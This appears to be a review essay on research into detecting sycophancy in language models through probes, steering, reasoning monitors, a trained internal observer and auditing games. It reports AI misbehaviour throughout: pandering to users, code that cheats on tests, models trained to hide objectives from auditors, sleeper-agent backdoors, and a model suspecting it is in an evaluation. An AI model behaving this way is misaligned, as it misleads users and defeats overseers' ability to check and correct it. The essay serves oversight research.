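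The researchers then tested whether the decoder had found something that affects Llama's behavior. In one test, they adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder changed its answer, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and put the altered activations back into Llama. When the decoder read every layer, Llama's answers usually changed to match. A decoder that read only a middle layer identified attributes about as well, but edits made with it changed Llama's behavior much less.

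In the other test, they found small groups of neurons in Llama associated with France, India and South Korea. As they increased a group's activity, Llama increasingly treated the user as living in that country, and the decoder's answers changed to match, although it hadn't been trained on such edits. This is good evidence that the decoder was tracking information Llama used, not just guessing from the user's words.

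The decoder is itself a language model, so it is hard to see how it reaches its answers. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later Transluce design that first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, then answers questions using only that list, which people can inspect.

Choi and colleagues cite sycophancy as one reason to read a model's beliefs about its user. But their tests covered attributes such as gender, country and occupation, so they don't show whether the decoder can detect what a user hopes to hear.

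### Asking models what they assume

Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, studied more directly what models assume users want. They asked models to describe three possible "mental models" of the user, with a probability for each, before replying. When one user asked whether it was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets, GPT-4o put a 30% probability on the user knowing they might be in the wrong but wanting validation.

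The researchers ran 500 prompts from each of six data sets. In the three about personal advice and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions, appearing in 12–16% of them. The word "validation" appeared in about a quarter of the descriptions for these three data sets and in 2% of those for a general sample of chatbot conversations.

The models also scored nine assumptions from 0 to 1, such as whether the user wanted emotional support or was right. Replies tended to be more emotionally validating when the model gave a higher score for wanting emotional support (correlation 0.62), and to accept the user's framing of the problem when it gave a higher score for the user being right (correlation 0.47).

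These correlations don't show that the assumptions caused the replies. A user's distress may lead a model both to infer that the user needs support and to write something kind. The models also stated their assumptions before writing these replies, and Cheng and colleagues found that stating assumptions could itself increase sycophancy.

They also applied the scoring to eight long transcripts from six people who, like Allan Brooks, had been drawn into delusional conversations with a chatbot. With GPT-4o and Gemini, the scores for assumptions expected to encourage sycophancy rose as the conversations went on, but with Llama 70B they fell, possibly because that model handles long texts less well.

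### Changing the assumptions

To test for causation, Cheng and colleagues trained 63 probes on the activations of two Llama models. Each probe predicted the score a model had given to one of the nine assumptions. On held-out prompts, the average AUROC was 0.81–0.85 for the larger Llama and 0.72–0.81 for the smaller one.

Those figures cover only prompts with scores above 0.7 or below 0.3, which excludes the ambiguous cases. Many of the labels also came from GPT-4o or Gemini. If a probe can predict GPT-4o's assumption from Llama's activations, then Llama has encoded the relevant information, but it may not make the same assumption. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly detect wording that often accompanies an assumption.

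They then steered the models along the probes' directions and had another model rate the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of social sycophancy: emotional validation, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. The table counts only the statistically significant trends from strengthening four of the assumptions, each with seven probes.

| Assumption strengthened | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
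|---|---|---|
| User wants emotional support | More sycophancy | More validation and more indirectness with all seven probes |
| User wants information and guidance | Less sycophancy | Less validation with all seven, and less acceptance of the user's framing with six |
| User is right | More sycophancy | More validation with two, and more acceptance of the user's framing with three |
| User wants objectivity | Less sycophancy | More indirectness with six, and no clear change in the other two measures |

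The trends measure how consistently the scores moved as steering became stronger, not how far. For example, the effect on accepting the user's framing was small, though consistent for some assumptions.

The result for objectivity was the opposite of what Cheng and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that a model steered away from objectivity becomes more opinionated and therefore more direct. As well as making the models less direct, steering towards objectivity made them more likely to adopt users' factual errors and less likely to correct false beliefs about cancer. Developers who used the probe's name to decide which way to steer could have made pandering worse while trying to reduce it.

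Most of the other directions had little effect on factual sycophancy, perhaps because steering can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. The clearest results were for emotional validation, but the rating instructions count phrases such as "I am sorry to hear this" as validating, and a grieving user may reasonably want to read that. The experiment is therefore good evidence that these directions affect how comforting a model is, but much weaker evidence that they affect whether it tells the truth.

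### What people expect from AI

Cheng and colleagues propose that models overestimate how much users want reassurance because they learn from conversations between people. To test this, they showed crowdworkers 48 pairs of questions and 50 Reddit posts about personal conflicts. In each pair, one question hinted that the asker wanted reassurance, as in "This plan won't backfire, will it?", and the other asked for an assessment.

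Some workers said what kind of support the writer was seeking. Others imagined asking an AI the question and said what kind of support they would expect. The table shows how often workers chose reassurance or emotional support over objective information.

| | What the writer is seeking | What people expect from an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions hinting at reassurance | 94% | 58% |
| Reddit posts | 68% | 54% |

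So people expected AI to be more objective than other people usually are. The two groups answered differently worded questions, which could explain some of the difference. But in a further test, workers judged what the writers of various messages wanted, and they again inferred a stronger wish for information and practical help when they believed a message was addressed to an AI.

More than half the answers in the table still favored reassurance or emotional support from the AI, so a model that assumes a user wants comfort will often be right. Cheng and colleagues note that expectations may also differ from preferences. Someone may expect facts from a chatbot because they doubt that it can console them. Correcting the model's assumption also would not guarantee an honest answer, since a user who does want reassurance may still be wrong about the facts.

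### When the assumption doesn't lead to sycophancy

In a follow-up, *Social Priors* (October 2026), Kumar, Eilender and Anderson show that a model can assume a user wants validation without providing it. They trained copies of Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports about people who use AI. Depending on the copy, the documents said that most users want to help others, advance their own legitimate goals, complete tasks or exploit people. The researchers then gave each copy and the original model 300 requests for advice and used Cheng and colleagues' method to elicit its assumptions.

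| Model | Correlation between assuming the user wants validation and giving it |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.31 |
| Users want to help others | 0.15 |
| Users pursue their own legitimate goals | 0.34 |
| Users want to complete tasks | 0.35 |
| Users exploit people | −0.02 |

The link between what a model assumed about users and how it behaved held in four of the five variants. The fifth, trained on documents about exploitative users, was more inclined than the others to score users as wanting validation rather than objectivity, but its replies were the least sycophantic on all three measures. It described users in terms of manipulation, deception or taking advantage of others on 36% of requests, compared with at most 8% for the other models. Users' perceived wish for validation may have influenced this model less because it associated that wish with bad intentions.

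Even in the original model, the assumption accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in validation (0.31² ≈ 0.10). Kumar and colleagues measured what the models said about users, not their activations, so a probe might have found a stronger link. But a more accurate probe would still measure what the model thinks the user wants, not how it acts on that belief.

### From a user model to pandering

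A *user model* is what a model represents about the person it is answering, including what that person wants. Ordinary helpfulness depends on it. A doctor who notices that a patient is frightened may explain a diagnosis more gently without changing it, and a good chatbot should be able to do the same.

Suppose 40 of 100 users hope for a particular answer. The model recognizes this in all 40 cases but changes its verdict in only 10. A perfect probe for this recognition would flag all 40 cases, so using it to detect changed verdicts would produce 30 false alarms. Improving the probe wouldn't remove them, because the model did recognize the user's hope in those 30 cases.

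Choi and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that tailoring an answer is probably legitimate if a fully informed user would endorse it. This standard is sensible but hard for a weaker overseer to apply. The user would object to the diagnosis if they knew it was wrong, but they don't know.

An experiment could instead use *causal mediation analysis* to measure how much of the shift in an answer passes through the user model. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) applied this method to users' personal attributes in *What Kind of User Are You?*. They measured how information about a user changed a model's internal representation, and how changing that representation affected the model's behavior. They found a causal effect in every model they tested.

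A similar test for pandering would begin with paired prompts:

1. The tester asks questions with and without the user's opinion. Suppose the model agrees with the user 90% of the time with the opinion and 60% without it.
2. The tester asks the version with the opinion again, but replaces the activations that represent what the user wants with those from the version without it.
3. If agreement falls from 90% to 65%, the representation accounts for 25 of the 30 percentage points.

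The test needs several controls. Replacing an unrelated part of the activations should have little effect, or the fall might only show that editing disrupts the model. The model should also still respond to a credible source after the edit; otherwise, the edit has removed useful evidence along with the user's wishes. Finally, the tester has to score the verdict separately from the tone, because an edit that only makes the answer less comforting doesn't show that the model's beliefs about the user distorted the answer's content.

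The test doesn't require knowing the right answers, so a weaker overseer could interpret the results. But it requires access to the model's activations, which ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have. They would have to rely on the developer or an outside auditor to run the test.

If agreement stayed at 90%, the model's beliefs about its user might not have affected its answers, or the tester might have edited the wrong direction. To tell these apart, the tester could first check that the same edit changes something that should depend on the user's wishes, such as how gently the model delivers bad news.

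## Can probes tell sycophantic agreement from honest agreement?

A model can recognize what a user hopes to hear and still answer honestly, so researchers have also trained probes on the agreement itself. Many of these probes score almost perfectly in tests. But the tests mostly use questions with known answers, and in several the reply's wording already shows what the probe detects.

### Separating the kinds of agreement

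Vennemeyer and colleagues looked for separate directions in model activations for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. They built short exchanges about sums and simple facts, such as which country a city is in, with the user's claim sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and added praise to some of the replies. For each behavior, they averaged the activations for examples with it and subtracted the average for examples without it. The difference is a direction that can serve as a probe.

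The early layers of Qwen3-30B distinguished agreement from disagreement, but their directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07, and between layers 20 and 30 the probes distinguished the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. Praise had its own direction throughout. Steering along any one of the three directions changed the corresponding behavior and left the others almost unchanged, so a developer who removes a model's flattery may leave its sycophantic agreement intact.

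On these easy questions, the unsteered model almost never agreed with a false claim, so most of the sycophantic examples must have come from the researchers' templates. Vennemeyer and colleagues report that the behaviors also stayed separate in harder tests, including free-flowing conversations where the pressure to agree was only implicit.

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, wrote a larger data set of paired conversations. In both conversations of a pair, a user states a claim and the assistant agrees in the same words, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. For example, one user might say that a man serves in the US Army, and the other that he serves in the Marine Corps. Since the assistant always agrees, a probe could get a perfect score by detecting that the user's claim is false, without detecting any tendency to please.

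Probes do this better on larger models. On the plain true and false statements behind these conversations, the AUROC rose from 0.82 for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 0.94 for one with 72 billion. Wu and Wei found that errors on the sycophancy task fell with model size in the same regular way.

A probe of this kind would still help a weaker overseer who doesn't know whether the claim is true. If a model agrees with a claim that its activations represent as false, it would probably have answered differently without the user's opinion. But there is little signal for the probe to detect when the model is unsure of the answer, which is when a user's opinion can most easily change its answer.

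Researchers also have to include genuine agreement among the examples that the probe learns to reject. Otherwise, the probe may learn to detect any kind of agreement. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), 29% of the examples to reject were genuine agreements, and the probe reached an AUROC of 0.940.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows that steering a model without separating sycophantic from honest agreement can reduce both. Buchan told Llama 3 8B opposite things about 25 topics and counted it as sycophantic on the topics where it usually agreed with both, for example that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering along the difference between disagreement and agreement reduced its agreement on those topics by 89%, but also reduced its agreement with correct statements, such as that the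 Earth is round, by 14%.

Llama's activations differed between the two kinds of agreement, but the steering direction didn't use that difference. Almost all the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, while the comparison statements were facts, so the difference may partly have reflected the subject matter rather than sycophancy.

### Giving in to an objection

Other probes are designed to detect when a model gives in to an objection. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked two small models factual questions and then objected, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" A probe on Gemma 3 4B was up to 99.6% accurate at identifying whether the model abandoned a right answer.

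The researchers also probed *attention heads*, the components that let a model draw on earlier parts of a text. Only a few heads in the middle layers carried a strong signal, and these attended mostly to the user's expression of doubt. When the researchers steered these heads, Gemma gave up 34.4% of its right answers, down from 40.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B gave up 25.0%, down from 51.7%.

An overseer can see without a probe that a model has changed its answer, but it is hard to tell whether the first answer was right. After the objection, 21% of all Gemma's answers changed from right to wrong and 11% from wrong to right. The paper's examples compare a model that abandons a right answer with one that keeps it, so the probe's high accuracy doesn't show that it could tell a harmful change from a helpful one.

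An overseer might also want one probe to cover both facts and opinions. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) tested whether a probe trained on one works on the other. In the factual conversations, the user pushed back after an assistant corrected a false claim. In the opinion conversations, the user pushed back after the assistant stayed neutral on the user's strongly held opinion. Gemma 3 12B or Llama 3.1 8B then wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labeled whether the reply gave in. The table shows the probes' AUROCs.

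| Trained on | Tested on | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Factual | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| Opinion | Opinion | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Factual | Opinion | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Opinion | Factual | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| Both | Factual | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Both | Opinion | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemma represented factual and opinion sycophancy similarly, but Llama did not. A developer who tested a factual probe only on factual questions would not have known that it was nearly useless on opinion questions in Llama. Training the probe on both kinds of sycophancy solved the problem here, but only because the researchers knew which second kind to include.

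Baez and colleagues balanced the length of the conversations and varied the user's objections, so the probes couldn't rely on those cues. But GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the conversations, and a person who checked 100 of the labels agreed with 88. The probes therefore learned to reproduce a good reader's judgments. To show that a probe adds anything to reading the text, researchers have to compare it with a method that uses only the text.

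### What the text already shows

In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) compared probes with model judges that read the replies. For each prompt, they had a model rewrite a neutral reply three times to be increasingly sycophantic, and three times in the opposite direction. They then used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of simpler features, and kept only the features that grew stronger with each step towards sycophancy or away from it.

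A classifier using these features sorted replies into sycophantic, neutral and rejecting with 98.3% accuracy, compared with 54–64% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. An ordinary probe that used all the features also scored 98.3%, so selecting features made no difference on the main test. Selection did help on three sets of unfamiliar scenarios, where the classifier scored at least 98.3% and the ordinary probe scored 90–97%.

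The comparison with Gemini is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labeled each reply by what they had asked for, not by how sycophantic it turned out to be. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the supposedly neutral replies an average score of 6 on a scale from −10 (extreme rejection) to 10 (extreme sycophancy). Bohacek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model that wrote the replies is sycophantic by default. If a judge called one of these replies sycophantic, the test counted that as a mistake, even though the judge may have been right. The probes were also trained on replies produced in the same way, while the judges had only definitions and, in some tests, a few examples.

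A fairer baseline for a probe is a classifier that trains on the same labels but is given only the text. *Sycophantic Anchors* (Duszenko, 2026) made this comparison with four small reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The models got science questions they could usually answer correctly. In the test conversations, a user first described a personal connection to the subject and then suggested a wrong answer. For example, one user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that tidal waves were a typical event at tectonic plate boundaries.

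To find where a model gave in, Duszenko cut its reasoning off after each sentence and had it finish 20 times from there. If including a sentence made right answers much rarer, that sentence was a *sycophantic anchor*. In the tsunami case, the anchor was the sentence in which the model cited the fate of the village as a reason to lean towards the user's answer.

At the end of the prompt, before the reasoning began, probes were 55–68% accurate, where guessing would give 50%. By the last word of the anchor, accuracy was 73–78%. Duszenko concludes that sycophancy builds up during reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. The evidence for this is stronger in the Llama-based model, where accuracy rose from 55% to 73%, than in the smallest Qwen-based model, where it rose from 68% to 77%. In that Qwen-based model, about two-thirds of the improvement over guessing was already there at the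 end of the prompt. A simple probe can also miss information that is present in another form. Still, if sycophancy is determined only during reasoning, an overseer who reads the model's beliefs about the user beforehand can't know whether the answer will be sycophantic.

The next table compares the probes with a classifier that used only word frequencies. A sentence counts as an anchor if it changed the share of right answers by at least 20 percentage points.

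| Model | Probe | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 91.9% | 76.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 74.0% | 74.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 75.2% | 72.3% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 67.2% | 75.9% |

The probe was clearly better than the text classifier on one model, about as good on two, and worse on Falcon. Duszenko suggests that Falcon, which combines two types of architecture, stores the signal in a part that the probes didn't read. Even if that is right, an overseer of Falcon would have done better with the text classifier, which counts words, than with the probe.

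This comparison matters because a probe helps an overseer only if it catches sycophancy that the text doesn't already show. Suppose careful reading exposes 70 of 100 sycophantic answers and a probe exposes 80, including 65 of the same ones. The probe then catches 15 of the 30 answers that an overseer with only the text would miss. Word frequencies are also a weak baseline. A capable model reading the same sentences might close much of the gap on Llama, and Duszenko's table doesn't rule that out.

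### Questions without known answers

To label an agreement as sycophantic, most of these researchers needed to know that the user was wrong. Overseers need a probe for questions where they don't know whether the user is wrong, so they have to train it on questions where they do know and hope that it generalizes.

Probes face the difficulty that Christiano and colleagues described with their two reporters. A probe trained on claims that people can check might learn to detect what the model represents as false, or only what most people would call false, and its score on those claims wouldn't show which. A probe that had learned the second would approve an answer that panders to a popular mistake.

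Probes often lose accuracy even when the change from their training data is much smaller. The probe that scored 0.940 in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours* reached at best 0.879 on mathematics, a subject outside its training data. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that probes for false statements that models make up failed to carry over even between similar sets of questions. An overseer without known answers can't measure such a loss, so it can't tell how far to trust the probe.

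Researchers can avoid part of the problem by not labeling sycophancy directly. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) trains a truth probe on neutral prompts, then compares the probe's reading with the model's explanation under pressure from a user. A large gap suggests that the model is defending an answer it represents as wrong. The method needs no examples of sycophancy to compute the gap, but training the probe still requires questions with known answers.

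Paired prompts could supply labels even when the correct answers are unknown. A developer could ask each question with opposite opinions attached and label the agreement as sycophantic if the answer changes to match the opinion, much as Buchan did with cats and dogs. A probe trained on these labels would predict the result of a paired-prompt test from a single conversation. That would be useful in long conversations, which are hard to repeat with only the opinion changed. But the probe would learn to miss the same cases the test misses, and running the test itself is more direct when an overseer can ask the question again.

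### Deception that nobody planted

Many deception probes have worked on models that researchers deliberately trained to deceive. Wen and colleagues tested whether this kind of probing also works on the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF produced in their study of human evaluators.

The planted deception came from a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed programs whenever a certain trigger appears in the prompt. The original probe for it starts from a simple contrast, such as the model's activations when it answers yes versus no to "Are you a helpful AI?" Wen and colleagues tried to improve the method by adding a small neural network and searching for the best layer and settings. Probing detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs with an AUROC of 99.3%, but even the best version did little better than chance on the model trained with ordinary RLHF.

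One likely reason is that a sleeper agent has to represent whether the trigger is present, which gives a probe a clear signal to detect. Ordinary RLHF creates no such signal. Here it rewarded answers that scored well on a proxy for human judgment, and a model with 7 billion parameters may often not have represented its mistakes as mistakes. If so, no probe could have found them. The test concerned wrong answers that look right, not answers fitted to an evaluator's opinion, but in both cases a high score on staged examples doesn't show that a probe works on behavior that arises by itself.

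Later research has narrowed this gap but not closed it. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues on models trained with rewards that a program can check. A probe built for the task and refitted to the trained model could still distinguish code that cheated on its tests from honest code, while general deception probes did much worse. Wen and colleagues developed their method from a general probe, which may partly explain why it failed. But developers can only refit a probe for a particular task if they have already identified examples of cheating.

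The closest test for sycophancy comes from the AI company Goodfire. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) worked with OLMo 3, which Blank and colleagues had found becomes more sycophantic during ordinary preference training. The Goodfire team used the version from before this training to build a direction for giving in to a user's objection. This direction detected sycophancy with an AUROC of 0.981.

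They then repeated the preference training, this time penalizing the model for relying on that direction. Sycophancy stayed near its earlier level, and the model kept most of the abilities the training was meant to add. Training against a detector often makes it less reliable, and here the original probe's AUROC fell to 0.931. A newly fitted linear probe still separated the cases perfectly at every step.

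Nobody had planted this sycophancy, so the result is more encouraging than success on a sleeper agent. But the behavior is still visible, because the model takes back its answer when the user says it is wrong. When Fel and colleagues had another model describe the text that most strongly activated their direction, the descriptions mostly mentioned formatting and the boundaries between passages. They mentioned agreement only in the first eight layers, where the direction responded to the opening words of replies like those used to build it. A probe that relies on such openings would be less useful against a model that panders without them.

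Probes that look for a conflict between a model's words and its beliefs can also miss a model that believes the false claim it makes, as Haralambiev argues in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026).

### False alarms when sycophancy is rare

Even a probe that carries over perfectly can mislead an overseer if sycophancy is rare. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are sycophantic, and a probe catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. In 1,000 answers there are

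50 × 0.9 = 45 correct alarms

950 × 0.1 = 95 false alarms

so the probe is right in 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%. An overseer who treated every alarm as proof would reject about two honest answers for each sycophantic one. On a test set with equal numbers of both, like the one Baez and colleagues used, the same probe would be right in 90% of its alarms.

This probe is reasonably good. If its scores for sycophantic and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.965, similar to many of the results above. An overseer can reduce false alarms by raising the score needed to flag an answer. If the probe flagged only 1% of honest answers, about three-quarters of the flagged answers would be sycophantic, but it would catch only 59% of the sycophantic answers.

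The lower threshold makes more sense if a flag only prompts a further check. The 140 flagged answers contain 45 of the 50 sycophantic ones, and the other 860 contain only five. An overseer who can't run a paired-prompt test on every answer could test only the flagged ones, which would take about a seventh as many tests.

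## What do the model's written reasoning and full audits add?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an overseer more to check. In *reasoning monitoring*, a second model, often a weaker one, reads this reasoning and judges whether the user's preference changed the answer. The monitor can do this without having the right answer, because it only has to find where the model chose to suit the user.

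Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best on problems that the model can't solve without writing down intermediate steps. Taking the side a user prefers requires few steps, so a model can do it without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Stated and implied preferences

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) introduces FACE-Eval, a test that measures how often this happens. It has 100 scenarios with no single right answer, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The researchers added information about the user's leanings, for example towards liberal or conservative politics. An *explicit* cue summarized the preference in a few sentences. An *implicit* cue was raw material, such as emails, Slack messages or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. The cue appeared either in the user's message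 or in the output of a tool, such as a search of the user's inbox.

Across 15 open models, answers followed an explicit cue in the user's message 58% of the time and an implicit cue from a tool 43% of the time. These figures cover only scenarios where the model took no firm side without the cue, but they still overstate the cue's effect because some answers would have matched it anyway. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, October 2026) measured the effect by comparing answers with and without the cue. In three small models, explicit cues shifted answers by 34–46 percentage points and implicit cues by 24–27.

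Gema and colleagues then checked whether the models had written down a decision to tailor the answer. All 15 models wrote it down less often for implicit cues than for explicit ones, and less often for cues from a tool than for the same text in the user's message. Instructing the models to state how each source had shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between tools and user messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models wrote down their decisions less often for user messages.

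### How often a monitor could tell

Gema and colleagues gave GPT-5.6-Luna the conversation and the model's reasoning and answer, and asked it to score how much the model had tailored the answer to the user. Its AUROC was 0.71–0.73, depending on the type of cue. If the scores for tailored answers and for other answers follow bell curves of equal width, it would catch about a third of the tailored answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the others.

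The written reasoning added very little. Showing it to the monitor along with the conversation and the answer raised the AUROC by 0.01–0.02 when the cue was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o mini, a weaker monitor, gained 0.02–0.03 from the reasoning with every type of cue.

The labels make the true accuracy uncertain. Some answers were counted as tailored only because they happened to match the preference, and no monitor could have recognized those. But the comparison cases included conversations with no cue at all, which are easy to identify as not tailored. FACE-Eval also includes preferences about expertise, and adjusting an explanation for a novice isn't necessarily pandering.

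Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested whether monitoring still works after developers train models to reason more briefly, which saves money. Their monitor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read only the reasoning, but the researchers told it what the cue was. They couldn't tell which individual answers the cue had caused, so they estimated its share of the answers that followed it. They used the formula that gave one-third for a model that agrees with a view 90% of the time when it is stated and 60% when it isn't. The monitor got full marks for detection if it flagged at least that estimated share of the answers that followed the cue. The final score was the detection score multiplied by a measure of how rarely the monitor raised false alarms.

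On this scale, no model's score for sycophancy fell by more than 0.08, even when its reasoning was up to 70% shorter. This suggests that shortening the reasoning does little harm to monitoring, but a high score doesn't show that the monitor flagged the right answers. In the example, a monitor that flagged a third of all answers at random would get the maximum score for detection and 0.67 overall.

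Length limits did more harm in a second test, which added misleading hints such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer" to medical questions. Under the tightest limit, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62. The model often still mentioned the hint but presented it as confirming its own clinical argument. An overseer whose own opinion is presented this way has little reason to suspect that it influenced the answer.

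### Training an observer inside the model

A monitor that reads text can't see what a model computed but didn't write. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (November 2026) tries to overcome this by giving a model a third role, alongside the user and the assistant, called the *observer*, which answers questions about the assistant. The observer and the assistant use the same network, so the observer has access to the computation that produced the assistant's reply as well as to the text. The assistant never sees the observer's answers.

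The researchers trained the observer in Qwen3.6-27B on questions whose answers they could check against the assistant's behavior:

- **Predictions.** The observer saw a user's message and answered a question about the coming reply, such as how it would begin.
- **Hidden traits.** The researchers secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as speaking like a pirate. The observer saw the reply but not the instruction, and answered questions about the assistant's behavior.
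- **Edited prompts.** The observer estimated how often the assistant would behave in a certain way if the researchers changed the prompt.

The first two kinds supplied about 25,000 examples each. For the third, the researchers used reinforcement learning with the reward 1 − (p − y)², where p is the observer's estimate and y is the measured rate. If the behavior occurs 20% of the time, an estimate of 80% gets a reward of 0.64 and an estimate of 30% gets 0.99. This rewards the observer for accuracy, not for pleasing anyone. Further training kept the assistant's own answers close to the original model's.

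To test the observer on sycophancy, the researchers used 1,500 moral dilemmas from the same Reddit forum as ELEPHANT. They asked the assistant about each dilemma 15 times, in three neutral wordings, and kept those on which its verdict was stable. They then added a user opinion opposing that verdict and asked five more times. The 750 cases in which at least four of the five answers adopted the user's view counted as sycophantic, and the 750 in which at least four kept the original verdict counted as not sycophantic.

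The observer saw one conversation containing the user's opinion and had to say whether the verdict would have differed without that opinion. This meant predicting the result of a paired-prompt test from a single transcript, which the observer could do without a correct moral answer.

| Method | AUROC for sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.863 |
| Assistant trained for honesty, with a special honesty prompt | 0.868 |
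| Assistant trained for honesty, asked directly | 0.81–0.83 |
| Original assistant, asked directly | 0.754* |
| GLM-5.3, a larger model, reading the transcript | 0.697* |
| Decoder reading the assistant's activations | 0.638* |
| Larger models trained on the observer's data | about 0.6 |

\* Measured on 400 cases.

The last row is good evidence that the observer uses something inside the model. Two larger models that learned from the same questions and answers but didn't share the assistant's network did little better than chance. But on sycophancy, the observer did no better than an honesty-trained assistant with the right prompt. Across five kinds of misbehavior, the observer averaged 0.907 and that method 0.884, and most of the difference came from a test of whether a model's values distort its numerical estimates.

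By the same bell-curve calculation, an AUROC of 0.863 means catching about 60% of sycophantic answers while wrongly flagging 10% of the rest. The observer would probably do worse in ordinary use, because the researchers left out borderline cases where the opinion changed only some of the answers. They also had the assistant answer without written reasoning and didn't compare the observer with a reasoning monitor, so the experiment doesn't show which works better.

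Training the observer also made the assistant's own reports more accurate. When the researchers asked the retrained assistant directly whether the user's opinion had changed its verdict, its answers had an AUROC of 0.902, although this was on a different set of cases. The researchers don't know why the reports improved. If the effect holds in other models, developers could give users a more trustworthy answer to this question without giving them access to the network. The researchers advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, since that could teach it to evade the observer.

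### The 2025 auditing game

Monitors judge one conversation at a time, whereas an *audit* examines a model for tendencies that nobody has described to the auditors. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could find such tendencies. They taught a model about flaws in reward models, then trained it to exploit some of those flaws and not to reveal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it.

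Three teams discovered the aim. They had the model's weights and training data, and their techniques included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to provoke revealing behavior, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only prompt the model, did not. Deeper access therefore seems to matter, but one team without it is too few to measure how much.

The hidden aim was to please reward models, whatever the user believed, so the game is closer to Højmark and colleagues' experiments on following a grader than to a test for pandering. The researchers had also planted the aim through documents that the teams could search, whereas pandering that arises from thousands of slightly biased ratings might leave no such documents.

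### Audits of flattering and deferring models

A later benchmark, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), includes models that please users directly. Its 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Some flatter the user, some defer to users who are wrong, and some give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The researchers also trained the models not to disclose the behavior when asked.

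The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, working on its own with one extra tool at a time. It ended each investigation with ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows its success rate across all the models.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
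| Chat and forcing the start of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Chat and having the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and having the model continue plain text | 58.0% |

For the last three tools, a helper model generated many varied prompts. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. They work by taking the model out of the assistant's role, in which it had learned not to disclose its behavior. For instance, a model trained on documents about its own flaws may repeat what they say when it continues a piece of text.

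The best tool depended on the kind of pandering. Ordinary chat was enough to find flattery, which appears in most replies. Chat exposed deference to mistaken users in only 17 of 64 attempts, compared with 41 using Petri's summaries, probably because Petri holds longer conversations. Chat rarely exposed the favoritism towards Anthropic's researchers, and none of the tools that read or changed activations helped. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The auditor then found the favoritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. This method could help auditors catch a model that panders only to a few susceptible users, a problem Williams and colleagues identified, because the auditor doesn't have to guess who those users are.

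These successes depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against disclosure, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Auditors also raised false alarms. When one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, auditors who read descriptions of this mistook it for sycophancy. Allowing ten guesses hides how much such mistakes matter, since a real overseer wouldn't know which guess was right.

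### When a model suspects a test

Audits and paired-prompt tests both assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, has found reasons to doubt this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

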